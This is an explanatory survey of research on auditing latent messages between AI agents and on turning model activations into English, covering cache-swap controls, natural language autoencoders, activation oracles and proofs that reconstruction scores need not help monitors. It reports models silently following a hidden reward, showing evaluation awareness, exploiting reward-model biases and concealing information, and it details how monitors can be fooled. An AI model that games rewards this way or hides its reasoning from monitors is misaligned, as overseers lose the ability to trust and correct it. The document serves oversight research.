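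The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this task and on three ordinary benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions), and MedQA (medical licensing questions).

| Cache delivered | Registry | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right question | 100% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| From a registry without the answer | 24% | – | – | – |
| From another question | 11% | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |
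| Zeros | 2% | 93.0% | 96.2% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers | – | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No cache | – | 93.0% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

With the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 registry questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a registry of the same form that did not contain the answer, it got 23 to 25 per cent, as expected from guessing among four options. When the cache came from a different example, the receiver did worse than guessing because it followed the cache. About 64 per cent of its answers were the correct letter for that other example, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache contained no answer. This is a strong form of positive listening, since a false message produced a predictable wrong answer.

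The result held for two other sizes of Qwen and for Microsoft's phi-4, all at or near 100 per cent, and for Mistral Nemo, at 84 to 86 per cent. It also held when Cheng and colleagues rewrote the registry as short paragraphs of prose.

The registry may have reached the receiver through the keys and values that the sender stored while reading it, rather than through the latent thoughts. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of LatentMAS that discards the stored prompts and passes on only the newest latent thoughts. Accuracy fell to about 3.5 per cent, whether the receiver got the right cache or a mismatched one. This result is hard to interpret, however, because only about 19 per cent of the receiver's answers in this version were in a readable format.

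### Ordinary benchmarks

On the three ordinary benchmarks, which question the cache came from made almost no difference. A small difference in a sample doesn't prove that the true difference is small, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin. They fixed the margin in advance at 2.8 points, based on the gain over text that Zou and colleagues claim. Each result came from five runs of 500 questions.

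All seven combinations of Qwen model and benchmark passed. In one of them, the smallest Qwen on GSM8K, the right cache had a detectable advantage of 1.5 points. Mistral Nemo showed no detectable advantage, but its results varied too much to pass the test. The 2.8-point margin is generous, since the gains over text average only about 1.5 points, but four of the seven results would also have passed with a 1.5-point margin.

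On GSM8K, only 7 of the 500 mismatched caches came from a question with the same answer, so few are likely to have contained the right answer by luck. The GSM8K and ARC questions came from public training sets, and a model that had memorised them would depend less on the cache. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on official test questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points lower with the right cache than with the mismatched one. They could not test the programming benchmarks, where LatentMAS has some of its largest gains over text, because these have fewer than 500 problems.

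MedQA shows why the choice of control matters. Zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, and a researcher who stopped there might have credited the latent thoughts with all of them. Mismatching cost only 0.4. The scores in the table divide the total into three steps:

$$14.7 \approx 3.7+10.6+0.4$$

The first 3.7 points are the gap between a zeroed cache and no cache, so they measure the harm done by the zeros. A key of zeros gives $q\cdot k_i=0$, and $e^0=1$, so every blank position still takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. If the receiver's own tokens contribute 500 to the softmax denominator, 500 blank positions take half the attention weight.

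The next 10.6 points come from having a cache from any medical question. Part of this gain comes from the format of the answers. Without a cache, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82 per cent of the time on its own and 76 per cent with the cache, although the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions. Only the last 0.4 points depend on having the cache from the right question, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

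### Why a full cache can be useless

Despite these results, LatentMAS caches may still carry information on ordinary questions. The system made no use of the pairing on GSM8K, but it delivered invented facts perfectly when the receiver lacked them and so needed the cache.

Cheng and colleagues showed this most directly by putting the right registry in the receiver's prompt as text. The receiver then answered every question correctly, whether the cache came from the right registry, one without the answer or a mismatched one. The right cache contained the same information as before, but it could no longer improve the receiver's answers.

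On an ordinary benchmark, every LatentMAS agent could compute for itself any cache it receives. The planner and the solver, for example, have the same weights and get the same question, and the planner's latent steps involve no random choices. The solver's prompt also includes an instruction to ignore latent information that doesn't help.

The cache could still help by giving the solver the results of reasoning it would not otherwise have done. This benefit should be largest on problems that are hard for one copy of the model. A null result on easy questions does not show someone monitoring such a team that the caches are harmless, because a later agent may need what they contain.

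### Effects that cancel out

Zhang and Emu ran a similar audit of LatentMAS with five measures, three of them adapted from earlier work on learned codes.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message, and whether the sender's own answer was right |
| Positive listening | The receiver's word probabilities with the message and without it |
| Causal influence | The same probabilities with the right message and with another question's |
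| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the right message and with another question's |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the sender's message and with one that the receiver generated itself, using equal computation |

Content-attributable gain is the pairing effect that Cheng and colleagues measured. The self-substitution gap is a new measure of whether the team needed a second agent.

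With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, giving the receiver a cache lowered accuracy by 1.00 point. It would be natural to conclude that the cache did nothing much, but the effect has two parts:

$$-1.00=-6.17+5.17$$

Receiving a cache from another question lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points, and using a cache from the right question instead recovered 5.17 of them. So the receiver was using the content, but mainly to offset the disruption of receiving a cache. The sender's cache scored 2 points lower than one the receiver had made for itself, a difference that could be due to chance.

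This test used 100 questions, answered three times each, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model and benchmark with a larger sample and found the same pattern with smaller effects. Accuracy was 92.4 per cent with no cache, 89.2 with a mismatched one and 90.8 with the right one, which gives $-1.6\approx-3.1+1.5$. Zhang and Emu found the opposite signs for the larger Qwen3-8B, $+1.67=+3.96-2.29$, but used only 60 questions. Cheng and colleagues found no effect of pairing for that model.

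On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, the caches helped more. Qwen3-4B gained 15 points with the right problem's cache and 8.3 with another problem's, so 6.7 points depended on having the right one. This fits the idea that latent thoughts matter more when the receiver does poorly on its own. But the test used only 60 problems and one run, and the plausible range for the 6.7 points is 0.4 to 12.5.

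Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on 40 problems when it received the sender's cache, and it still gained 8.1 points when the cache came from a different problem. The sender's cache also scored 10 points higher than the receiver's own cache, so the receiver's own cache must have done about 8 points worse than one made for an unrelated problem. There is no obvious reason for that, and with 40 problems, 10 points is only four answers.

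### Three systems under one test

Liu describes both C2C and LatentMAS as "maximally informative". Cheng and colleagues also ran the registry test on C2C and KVComm and found three very different levels of transfer.

| System | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 6% |

KVComm delivered some of the registry. Accuracy was higher with the right cache in every run, but only by about 9 points. With C2C, changing whose registry the sender had read made no detectable difference, even though replacing the fuser's output with zeros lowered accuracy by 17 points. A C2C developer who relied on the zeroed cache as a control could easily have mistaken that 17-point difference for communication.

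Neither result is enough to judge the design. Fu and colleagues trained their fuser on text given to both models, so in training it never had to pass on information that only one model had. The pair of models that Cheng and colleagues tested appears in Fu and colleagues' published results only as one point on a chart. For KVComm, Cheng and colleagues used the setting that sends about 30 per cent of the layers, which can perform poorly even in Shi and colleagues' own results. With one pair of Qwen models, that setting scored 0.02 on the multi-article questions, compared with 0.13 for the receiver without help and 0.41 for sending 70 per cent of the layers.

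### Messages between diffusion models

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and revise the whole text repeatedly, instead of writing one word after another. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks that let one such model send four vectors of 128 numbers to another while both were still revising. They kept the language models themselves fixed.

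Gazzaev and colleagues used eight-option science questions that each depend on two facts, and gave one fact to each agent. The receiving agent answered 72.6 per cent correctly with no message, 80.8 per cent with the right message, and 46.8 per cent with a message from a question that had a different answer. The researchers describe the 34-point difference between right and wrong messages as the effect of content. Only about 8 of those points are a gain over no message, and the other 26 are harm from a misleading message. Both the gain and the harm show that the receiver uses the content, but only the gain measures how much the channel helps the team.

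The agents scored 87.8 per cent with one message sent just before the receiver answered, which was better than with four exchanges along the way. In another task, one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and the other had the table of codes. The second agent could not find the code until it knew which one to look for, so the agents needed to exchange messages earlier. They scored 100 per cent with repeated exchanges and 10.8 per cent with a single late one.

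### Use without a translation

Gazzaev and colleagues observe that testing whether a vector's content affects a decision doesn't require translating the vector into sentences. This is the main strength of the mismatched-message control, which works on a cache of any size and avoids the risk of a fluent but wrong translation. Because it produces no translation, it also can't show what the content is.

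Even on the registry test, a perfect score doesn't show what information the cache carried. The sender saw both the question and the registry, so its cache might have given the receiver all four pairings to look up, or just the letter of the correct answer. In the science task, Gazzaev and colleagues trained the sender's vectors to preserve the label of the answer, so the message might contain only a likely answer, such as "probably C", and nothing about the scientific fact.

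Changing one fact at a time gives a more specific result. When Gazzaev and colleagues altered an entry in the table of codes, the receiver gave the new code every time, so the message must have carried that code or something equivalent to it. Zhang and Emu instead propose starting with another question's cache and restoring parts of the right one until the receiver's preference for the right answer returns. This would show which layers or positions matter, but not what they mean.

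Researchers can swap a code because they wrote the table, but they can't use swaps to test for something they haven't thought of, such as a plan to mislead the user in a latent thought. To find that, they would need a way to form guesses about what a vector might mean, such as a model that translates hidden states into English. Swaps could then help check those guesses.

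## Turning a model's internal vectors into English paragraphs

An analyst could train a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to read one of the first model's internal vectors and guess its meaning in English. These guesses are hard to check because nobody has a correct translation of the vector to compare them with. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third model, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the vector from the English alone. A guess counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The verbaliser and the reconstructor together form a natural language autoencoder.

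This setup works like the picture-guessing games, with a hidden state in place of the picture. The verbaliser is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener, and both succeed if the reconstructor can rebuild the hidden state from the verbaliser's message. As in those games, the objective doesn't require the message to be true, or even to be in English.

### How the training works

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. The program records the hidden state $h$ for one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1.
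2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The program puts $h$ where the embedding of one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the target's lower layers, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat h(z)$.
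4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns from gradients in the ordinary way. In DIAL, gradients also passed back through the message to the sender, but they can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

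To turn this error into a score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with $V$, the average squared distance between a hidden state and the mean hidden state $\bar h$. They call the result the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE}=\frac{V-\mathcal L}{V}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average hidden state $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the hidden states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The Claude autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

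The score weights information by how far it moves the vector. A direction that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance can add at most 0.01, even if it matters a great deal to an auditor. Some information adds nothing. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four equally likely vectors of length 1 that point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's expected squared error is 2 whichever direction it guesses, the same as with no description.

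Training can't start from plain copies of the target, because a verbaliser that has never received a hidden state as input writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to produce these lists from the matching hidden states, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from this style.

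Claude sees the passage but not the vector, so its lists are guesses about what the vector contains. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meanings. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false claim can be paraphrased without changing its meaning.

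### What the descriptions turned up in Claude

Anthropic used the method in safety checks of its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers edited a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line already included "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts into vectors. They added the difference between these vectors to the model's hidden state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

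In that test, the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector difference. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, though neither word names a kind of number. The set-up was delicate, and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

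The descriptions also gave researchers leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the language the model would switch to well before the first foreign word, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

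The most widely reported finding in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concerns evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. They also flagged 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

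These percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If each description had a 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would flag 22 per cent of transcripts. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons. One description they counted, "Consistent with swebench task format", shows recognition of a benchmark but not suspicion of being watched.

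They tried to confirm the measure by making the test prompts more realistic. The rate then stayed the same or fell on all eleven tests, but this would also happen if the verbaliser were inferring from traces of the prompt that it looked like a test. A better check added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested, without changing the prompt. The rate rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it on all six tests where they tried this.

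Finally, the researchers ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included documents about a fictional research paper that listed this as one of the biases. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and auditors with other tools less than 3 per cent. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also held information from the fictional research. A clue could therefore have come from the verbaliser instead of the vector, which may not matter to an auditor but does matter to anyone who wants to know what the vector contains.

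### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims. For the couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and look for independent confirmation. They based these habits on claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it is unknown whether the habits work equally well for claims about what the model is computing.

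It is also impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because the method writes hundreds of tokens about every token.

Lek and colleagues measured the false claims in descriptions produced by the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model first answered questions about the source passage, such as its topic or tense, using only a description. Another judge then compared each claim in the description with the passage.

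| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

Some of the unsupported claims may accurately describe the vector, since a model can represent things its input doesn't mention. Others are plain errors. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

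A description can be mostly wrong and still useful because the reconstructor only needs to tell vectors apart. For example, a description that gives the wrong name can still indicate that the passage reveals the name behind a stage name. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Training rewards a description only for identifying the vector, even if its account of the vector is false.

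Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own and found that as the reconstruction score rose, the descriptions became better at distinguishing closely related passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An index of unsupported claims and bad writing also rose, with correlations to the score between 0.78 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the rise may depend on the model or on how the judges count such claims.

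### Starting from false descriptions

Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment that tested how much the warm start matters. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One began from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other from statements Claude was asked to write that were related to the passage but untrue. For instance, Claude wrote that a workshop on Latin American textile art traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages.

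| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Untrue statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The reconstruction scores are almost the same, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone which autoencoder wrote claims that were almost all implausible. The experimenters called these claims "implausible" rather than "false" because their judge compared them with the passage, not with the model's computation, for which there is no known correct description. A claim that a recipe is about dogs is very unlikely to describe what the model computed, but they could not rule it out.

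The same experimenters also tried a warm start in which every description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps. One possible explanation for the difference is that a sentence repeated for every vector carries no information and wastes space, while an untrue statement that varies with the passage can help the reconstructor once it has learned what the statement goes with. The accurate parts of the descriptions may also explain some of the result. Even when Claude was writing untrue statements, it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about the last word still reached 0.67.

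The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Even the ordinary autoencoder was right far less often than Anthropic's best ones appear to be, so the exact percentages may not hold in other setups. But one clear case is enough to establish the main finding, that a high score is possible even when almost none of the claims are plausible.

### Asking questions of a vector

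An autoencoder writes about whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained verbalisers to answer questions. An Activation Oracle receives one or more hidden states and a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?"

There is no reconstructor. The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, which come from the text that produced the vectors:

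- A system prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, say, and the oracle must describe the assistant's tone from vectors recorded in the conversation.
- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a review is positive.
- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that others had trained to conceal information. In one set, each model gave hints about a word without ever writing it. The oracle had learned only from the ordinary version of the model, so it could not have picked up the word in training. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52.

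Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and usually gives an answer even when it has little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built their own oracles, found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent. They also argue that an unprompted description, such as an autoencoder's mention of Russian, is better evidence, because asking whether the model represents the user as Russian suggests an answer.

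### Whose knowledge is it?

In every result so far, the verbaliser's answers may reveal nothing about the target. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so if it can recover the input text from the vector, it can answer most questions using that text and what it learned in training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a copy of the model without further training, while LatentQA trains the copy to answer questions, as Activation Oracles later did. On a standard benchmark of factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, LatentQA got 64 per cent right from Llama's vectors, and Llama got the same score from the text alone. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method can read vectors.

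They then built a test whose answers were not in the prompts. They trained target models on biographies of invented people and gave the verbalisers vectors from prompts that named those people. In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so a person's name hinted at their country. In the second they shuffled the facts, and in the third they made up the countries, foods and games as well. On country of origin, the trained verbaliser scored 72 per cent in the first version, 3 per cent in the second and zero in the third. When it was given vectors from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, because it was guessing from the names.

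The reverse test casts even more doubt on the verbaliser. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser and not to the target. A verbaliser that faithfully read the target's vectors should never give these answers, but the trained one named the correct made-up food 45 per cent of the time. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses from a short list, but the words on that list can only have come from the verbaliser.

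Karvonen and colleagues replied by running their own version with shuffled facts. An untrained copy of the model answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly, while the full oracles answered about 14 per cent correctly for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement must come from the vectors. Failures are harder to interpret, because the facts may not have been in the vectors. The target models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer.

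Together, the two sets of results show that verbalisers can convey information found in neither the text nor their own weights, but that they also fill gaps with their own knowledge without indicating it. With open models, about six in seven of the oracles' answers were still wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists recovery of input text as one reason oracles remain hard to evaluate, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that its verbaliser shares the background knowledge of the model it monitors.

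### Repairs by the developers

The method's developers don't seem to have replied directly to the false-descriptions experiment, but one of them, Dan Mossing, has since worked on both problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser became vaguer instead, writing "academic event" where it had previously named a university.

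In a version of the text-only comparison, Qwen3-8B had to estimate a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay author's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own vectors than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen didn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could infer this information from the text alone, and did much better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The verbaliser could have learned some of its skill at such guesses from another Claude model, which had written the warm-start descriptions.

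More training didn't always improve the descriptions. They became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even while the reconstruction score was still improving. During the first 100 training steps, they became better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but neither further training nor any of the changes to the method made them better at this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a vector may contain little about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

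### Pointing the tools at messages

All these tools were built for vectors inside a single model. Hidden states sent between agents are the same kind of vector, so in principle a verbaliser could read them too, but no one seems to have published a test of an autoencoder or an Activation Oracle on such messages.

LatentMAS would be the easiest system to try this on, because all its agents are copies of one model and a verbaliser trained on that model would work for all of them. But the verbaliser would have learned only from vectors produced by reading ordinary text, and latent thoughts are unlike those. The agents' messages are also KV caches, whereas the autoencoders and oracles accept only hidden states. An analyst would have to record the sender's hidden states before the sender passed on its cache, or train a new verbaliser on caches.

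Vectors from agents built on different models would be harder to put into English. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbaliser on Llama's vectors, it scored zero on currencies, while a Llama verbaliser scored 79 per cent. A car's 64-number message would be harder still, because the verbaliser would share no weights with the network that sent it and would have only the warm-start descriptions to connect the numbers to English.

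The registry task that Cheng and colleagues devised would make a good first test, because the analyst knows exactly what the sender read. If a description of the sender's hidden state names the correct entity, the analyst could change the name, rebuild a vector from each version of the description, and add the difference to the sender's state before the sender produces the rest of its message. The analyst would then check whether the receiver's answer changes to the new name. If it does, the description can be used to predict how the receiver uses the message, which neither a description nor a mismatched cache can show alone. The test would be hard to pass, because names are among the details that verbalisers most often get wrong.

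## Testing whether those paragraphs let a reader tell true from false

Someone who monitors a model needs to decide between claims about it rather than rebuild its vectors. For example, they may need to decide whether it answered a question from its own knowledge or because the user had hinted at the answer. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï tested how much the descriptions from two of Anthropic's released autoencoders help with such decisions, and proved that a reconstruction score can't measure this.

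### Rebuilding a vector and rejecting a false account

Denamganaï treats the verbaliser and the reconstructor as two agents playing a referential game, and borrows the classification of such games from Denamganaï and Walker's *ReferentialGym* (2020). In training, the two agents play the version in which the listener rebuilds the target. A monitor plays the version in which the listener picks the target from several candidates, which here are short accounts in English, only one of them true.

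Suppose a user asks a model about trademark law. A monitor reading the description of one hidden state might have to choose between "The user asks about trademark compliance" and "The user asks about copyright compliance". Training never requires the reconstructor to make such a choice. It outputs one vector, and the program measures that vector's distance from one target. The verbaliser can't tailor its description to the choice either, because it receives only the hidden state and not the statements that the monitor will later compare.

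Training could still help indirectly. If the hidden state for a trademark question differs from the one for a copyright question, the right word will bring the reconstructor closer to its target. But a description that conveys "legal advice about intellectual property" may already bring it most of the way, so the wrong word may make the reconstruction only slightly worse. Šekrst and Geld point to evidence of this from the method's developers, who deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting a false claim worsened it more if the claim was related to the passage than if it wasn't, so training partly rewards false claims that are close to the truth.

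Denamganaï conjectures that even an ideally trained autoencoder could identify every vector without helping a reader choose between a true account and a close rival. This has not been proved, and Denamganaï's proofs are about the score itself.

### Swapping two claims

Take any rule $\sigma$ that turns each possible text into another and never turns two texts into the same one, so that it can be reversed. Apply it to everything the verbaliser $V$ writes, and have the reconstructor $R$ reverse it before doing anything else. The new pair rebuilds exactly the same vectors as the old one:

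$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

Any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt vectors therefore stays the same. The argument is the same as the one about rotated messages, but with English texts in place of vectors.

For example, let $\sigma$ swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they appear. Suppose the original pair describes the conversation correctly and rebuilds its vector with a similarity of 0.9.

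| | Original pair | Relabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| The user's real question | trademark | trademark |
| Description that a monitor reads | "asks about trademark compliance" | "asks about copyright compliance" |
| Text after the reconstructor reverses the swap | – | "asks about trademark compliance" |
| Similarity of the rebuilt vector | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Account that the monitor picks | trademark (true) | copyright (false) |

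A monitor who knew about the swap would do as well as before. More generally, relabelling the descriptions has the same effect on a monitor's success as changing how the monitor interprets the original ones (Denamganaï's companion result). If $\sigma$ scrambled all texts at random, an ordinary reader would learn nothing from the descriptions, but the reconstruction score would still be 0.9.

So no reconstruction score guarantees that a reader can tell true from false. The proof doesn't show that training produces swapped codes, and Denamganaï accepts that the two kinds of success might go together in real autoencoders. Real training also penalises drift from the warm start, so a verbaliser that began by writing "trademark" in the right places would be penalised for changing to "copyright". But this penalty protects whatever the warm start taught, true or not. Zhang and Turner (2026) gave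 a practical example in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, where the autoencoder that began from untrue statements still reached nearly the normal score.

### What a description can add to the transcript

Denamganaï also proved a limit on how useful even an honest description can be. Let $Y$ record whether an account is true, and suppose that the transcript $T$ settles the matter, as it does for "the user asks about trademark compliance". The model computes its hidden state $h$ from the transcript, and the verbaliser writes its description $z$ from $h$ alone. Then

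$$I(Y;z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T)=H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing any evidence and $I$ is the amount of that uncertainty that a piece of evidence removes. Each step can lose information about the conversation but can't add any, because neither step goes back to look at the conversation. A monitor who has read the transcript has no uncertainty left for the description to remove.

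The limit applies to information, but a description can still make that information easier to use by spelling out something that was hard to notice in the text. This would explain why Qwen judged writers' native languages better from Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions than from the essays.

Claims about the model's own processing fall outside the rule because they also depend on the model's weights. Two models might both answer D to a prompt in which a professor recommends D, though one would have chosen D anyway and the other changed its answer to agree with the professor. The transcripts are identical, but "the professor's opinion changed the answer" is true of only one model. Their hidden states may differ, so a description could in principle reveal which model changed its answer. Someone with the weights could instead work everything out by running the model, but most readers of transcripts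 don't have them.

### Lineups with one true account

In the larger of two experiments, Denamganaï used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. The two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, processed 100 conversations, and 96 were usable for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, the model's autoencoder described one hidden state near the end of the assistant's reply.

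Another copy of Qwen read each conversation and wrote true accounts, one or two sentences long, of four aspects: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account with one claim changed, and up to eight more with two changed. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling adventure". A program discarded any altered version whose new words appeared in the conversation. Qwen also had to choose the true account over the altered version when it read them alongside the conversation in both orders. Testing both orders was necessary because Qwen was badly biased toward the first account it saw. When it compared two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28 per cent of the time.

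A monitor's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor can beat 0.5 with no evidence at all if the edited sentences sound slightly less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore scored every monitor again with evidence from a different conversation, the same control that Cheng and colleagues used when they delivered mismatched caches. The result of this second test is the floor, and the gain measures how far the right evidence takes the monitor from the floor to a perfect score:

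$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The main monitor was a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which read a description and named the account that followed from it. It scored 0.615 with Qwen's descriptions and 0.563 with descriptions of the wrong conversations, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 per cent. In a full lineup of nine accounts, those scores correspond to naming the true account about 32 per cent of the time with the right description and 22 per cent with the wrong one. Guessing would name it 11 per cent of the time.

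For comparison, Denamganaï built easier lineups in which the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations. A monitor could succeed at these by identifying the conversation, without checking any details. The table shows the judge's gains on both kinds of lineup. It also includes two other methods of turning a hidden state into text, an Activation Oracle (available only for Gemma) and the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into a list of likely next tokens.

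| Text the judge read | Right conversation, Qwen | Right conversation, Gemma | True account, Qwen | True account, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | – | 99.7% | 100% |
| Autoencoder's description | 73% | 77% | 12% | 26% |
| Activation Oracle's answer | – | 60% | – | 19% |
| Logit lens | 6% | 21% | 2% | 7% |

The descriptions were good evidence of which conversation the model had been reading, but not of what was true in it. Other monitors showed the same pattern. One was a probe, a simple formula trained to extract information from hidden states. Another was the reconstructor, which turned the description and every account into vectors and chose the account whose vector was closest to the description's. These monitors and the judge gained 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen when identifying the conversation. None gained more than about 18 per cent when choosing between the true account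 and its rivals.

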